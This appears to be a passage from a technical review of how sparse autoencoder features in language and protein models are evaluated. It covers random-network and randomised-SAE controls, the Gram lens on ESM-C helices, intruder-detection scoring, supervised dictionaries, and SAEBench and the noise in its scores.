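One likely explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. The word "enzyme" produces similar activations in many sentences, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and the description "the word enzyme" then predicts almost perfectly when the feature activates. Consistent with this, features from random models tended to respond to one or a few words in every layer, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. High scores may therefore reflect accurate descriptions of the features without showing anything about what the model learned.

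In Simon and Zou's control on ESM-2, by contrast, SAEs trained on a version of the model with shuffled weights matched no Swiss-Prot concepts. Matching a protein domain seems to require more than recognising single amino acids. The same might not hold for short DNA motifs, because a random network that kept six neighbouring letters together could give an SAE enough information to find CACGTG.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learned. In another, the encoder stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

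| Test | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because training can still change its directions a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to the starting one. But the versions with a completely frozen part also remained competitive. If an SAE can score this well with random directions, a high score is poor evidence that it has found the model's own features.

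### The Gram lens

Agreement tests and controls usually look at single filters or features, so they assume that these are the right parts to look at. The Gram lens avoids this assumption by comparing whole activations. The researcher whose DNA model had no CRP neuron describes it in *Weird features in protein LLMs*. For a protein, he takes the list of activations *h*(*i*) at each position, subtracts the average *m* over all positions, and scales the result to length 1:

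*u*(*i*) = (*h*(*i*) − *m*) / |*h*(*i*) − *m*|

similarity(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *u*(*k*, *i*) · *u*(*k*, *j*)

He then displays the similarities between all pairs of positions as an image. In an invented example with a three-position protein and two neurons, the average activation is (10, 10).

| Position | Activations | After subtracting the average | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (14, 13) | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) |
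| 2 | (3, 3) | (−7, −7) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 3 | (13, 14) | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |

The similarity of positions 1 and 3 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The full set is:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| Position 2 | −0.99 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| Position 3 | 0.96 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

The image would show that positions 1 and 3 are alike and position 2 is different. Without subtracting the average, all three similarities would be above 0.99 and the image would be almost uniform. However, subtracting the average also removes any feature that is equally active at every position.

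The repeating pattern that the researcher found in ESM-C's helices appears in the image as diagonal stripes seven positions apart. The activation at position 20, for example, would resemble those at positions 27 and 34 more than the one at position 23. If the model instead had one feature that was on throughout an alpha helix, all pairs of positions in the helix would look alike and the image would show a solid block. The researcher concludes that ESM-C represents a helix by this repeating pattern and not by a single direction. InterProt's SAE features for a different model, ESM-2, correspond to parts of the pattern, but a researcher would have to find all of them to see the whole pattern.

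Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the similarities, so the image doesn't depend on which neurons the model happens to use. For the same reason, the image can't show which features produce a pattern. The three directions *a*, *b* and *c* from the SAE example and their rotated counterparts would produce identical images if their features had the same activations. The researcher therefore regards the lens as a complement to SAEs.

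As he warns, an image may reflect the input rather than anything the model has learned. This could be partly true of the alpha-helix pattern. Long helices often wrap around one another, and those that do tend to have similar amino acids at every seventh position, so some of the repetition may already be in the sequence. Running the lens on an untrained copy of ESM-C would help show how much, but the post doesn't report this control.

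### Judging features without describing them

Most automatic scores for SAE features depend on a written description, so a poor score may mean that the feature is incoherent or only that the description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score features without a description. They show a judge five passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask which one is the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

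Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall, and more than 80% of the time for a third of the features. Across features, their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. A method that takes less compute, which checks whether a small model places the activating passages close together, correlated with the human scores at only 0.48.

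This is a sensible test of whether a feature's activations have something in common. But single-word features in a random network would probably pass it easily, so it needs the same control as the tests with descriptions. It would also be hard to use on DNA, which people can't read the way they read text.

A description-based score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing results stored for features of GPT-2 small. The passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the ninth token was usually the correct one. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked scored higher than the language models that read the descriptions. Researchers can detect this kind of flaw by shuffling the descriptions among the features and checking whether the score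 falls sharply, as it should if it depends on the descriptions.

### Supervised dictionaries and SAEBench

Another approach is to build a set of features by hand for a well-understood task and use it as the standard for an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who built such supervised dictionaries for a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, the right name to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is Mary.

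A simple way to build a supervised dictionary is to average the model's activations over all sentences in which Mary is the answer, then subtract the average over all sentences. The difference is a direction for "the answer is Mary". Repeating this for every name, and for other properties such as the order of the names, gives a direction for each property. If replacing Mary's direction with Anna's changes the model's output to "Anna", the directions are a reasonable standard, and researchers can test whether an SAE's features allow equally precise changes. But this only works for small tasks, because someone first has to know which properties matter. For a network trained on real DNA, choosing the properties would raise the same problem as the incomplete motif list.

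Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench* that no single score can replace the missing ground truth, and they combine eight. Reconstruction alone is a poor guide because an SAE with unlimited features could store a separate feature for every activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

Several of the other scores test whether an SAE separates concepts:

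- Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as the language of a text.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much the classifier improves at recognising professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

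These tests need labelled concepts but not a full list of the model's features. Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on other measures. For example, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse on the traditional measures but much better at separating concepts.

Choosing between scores is also difficult. For SAEs on vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard interpretability measures did not correlate with one another, or with a caption-based score that agreed with human judgements in a user study.

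### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin tested six of SAEBench's scores, including a newer form of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. He scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any variation was noise. From the standard deviation *s*, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, if each is scored once, for the difference to be reliable:

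smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 *s*

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automatic description of features | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score, so a single comparison means very little.

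A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. In most settings, sparse probing gave higher scores to SAEs whose features were closer to the true ones. On SCR, however, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. With 500 features removed, SCR had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better SAEs tended to score worse, and both SCR and TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained. Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

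The motif-recovery score would fail the same kind of check, since Koo and Eddy's networks had very different scores but detected the planted motifs about equally well.

Even the better SAE scores are unreliable for detecting small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. On several scores, including the original sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best for each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen among them largely by luck.
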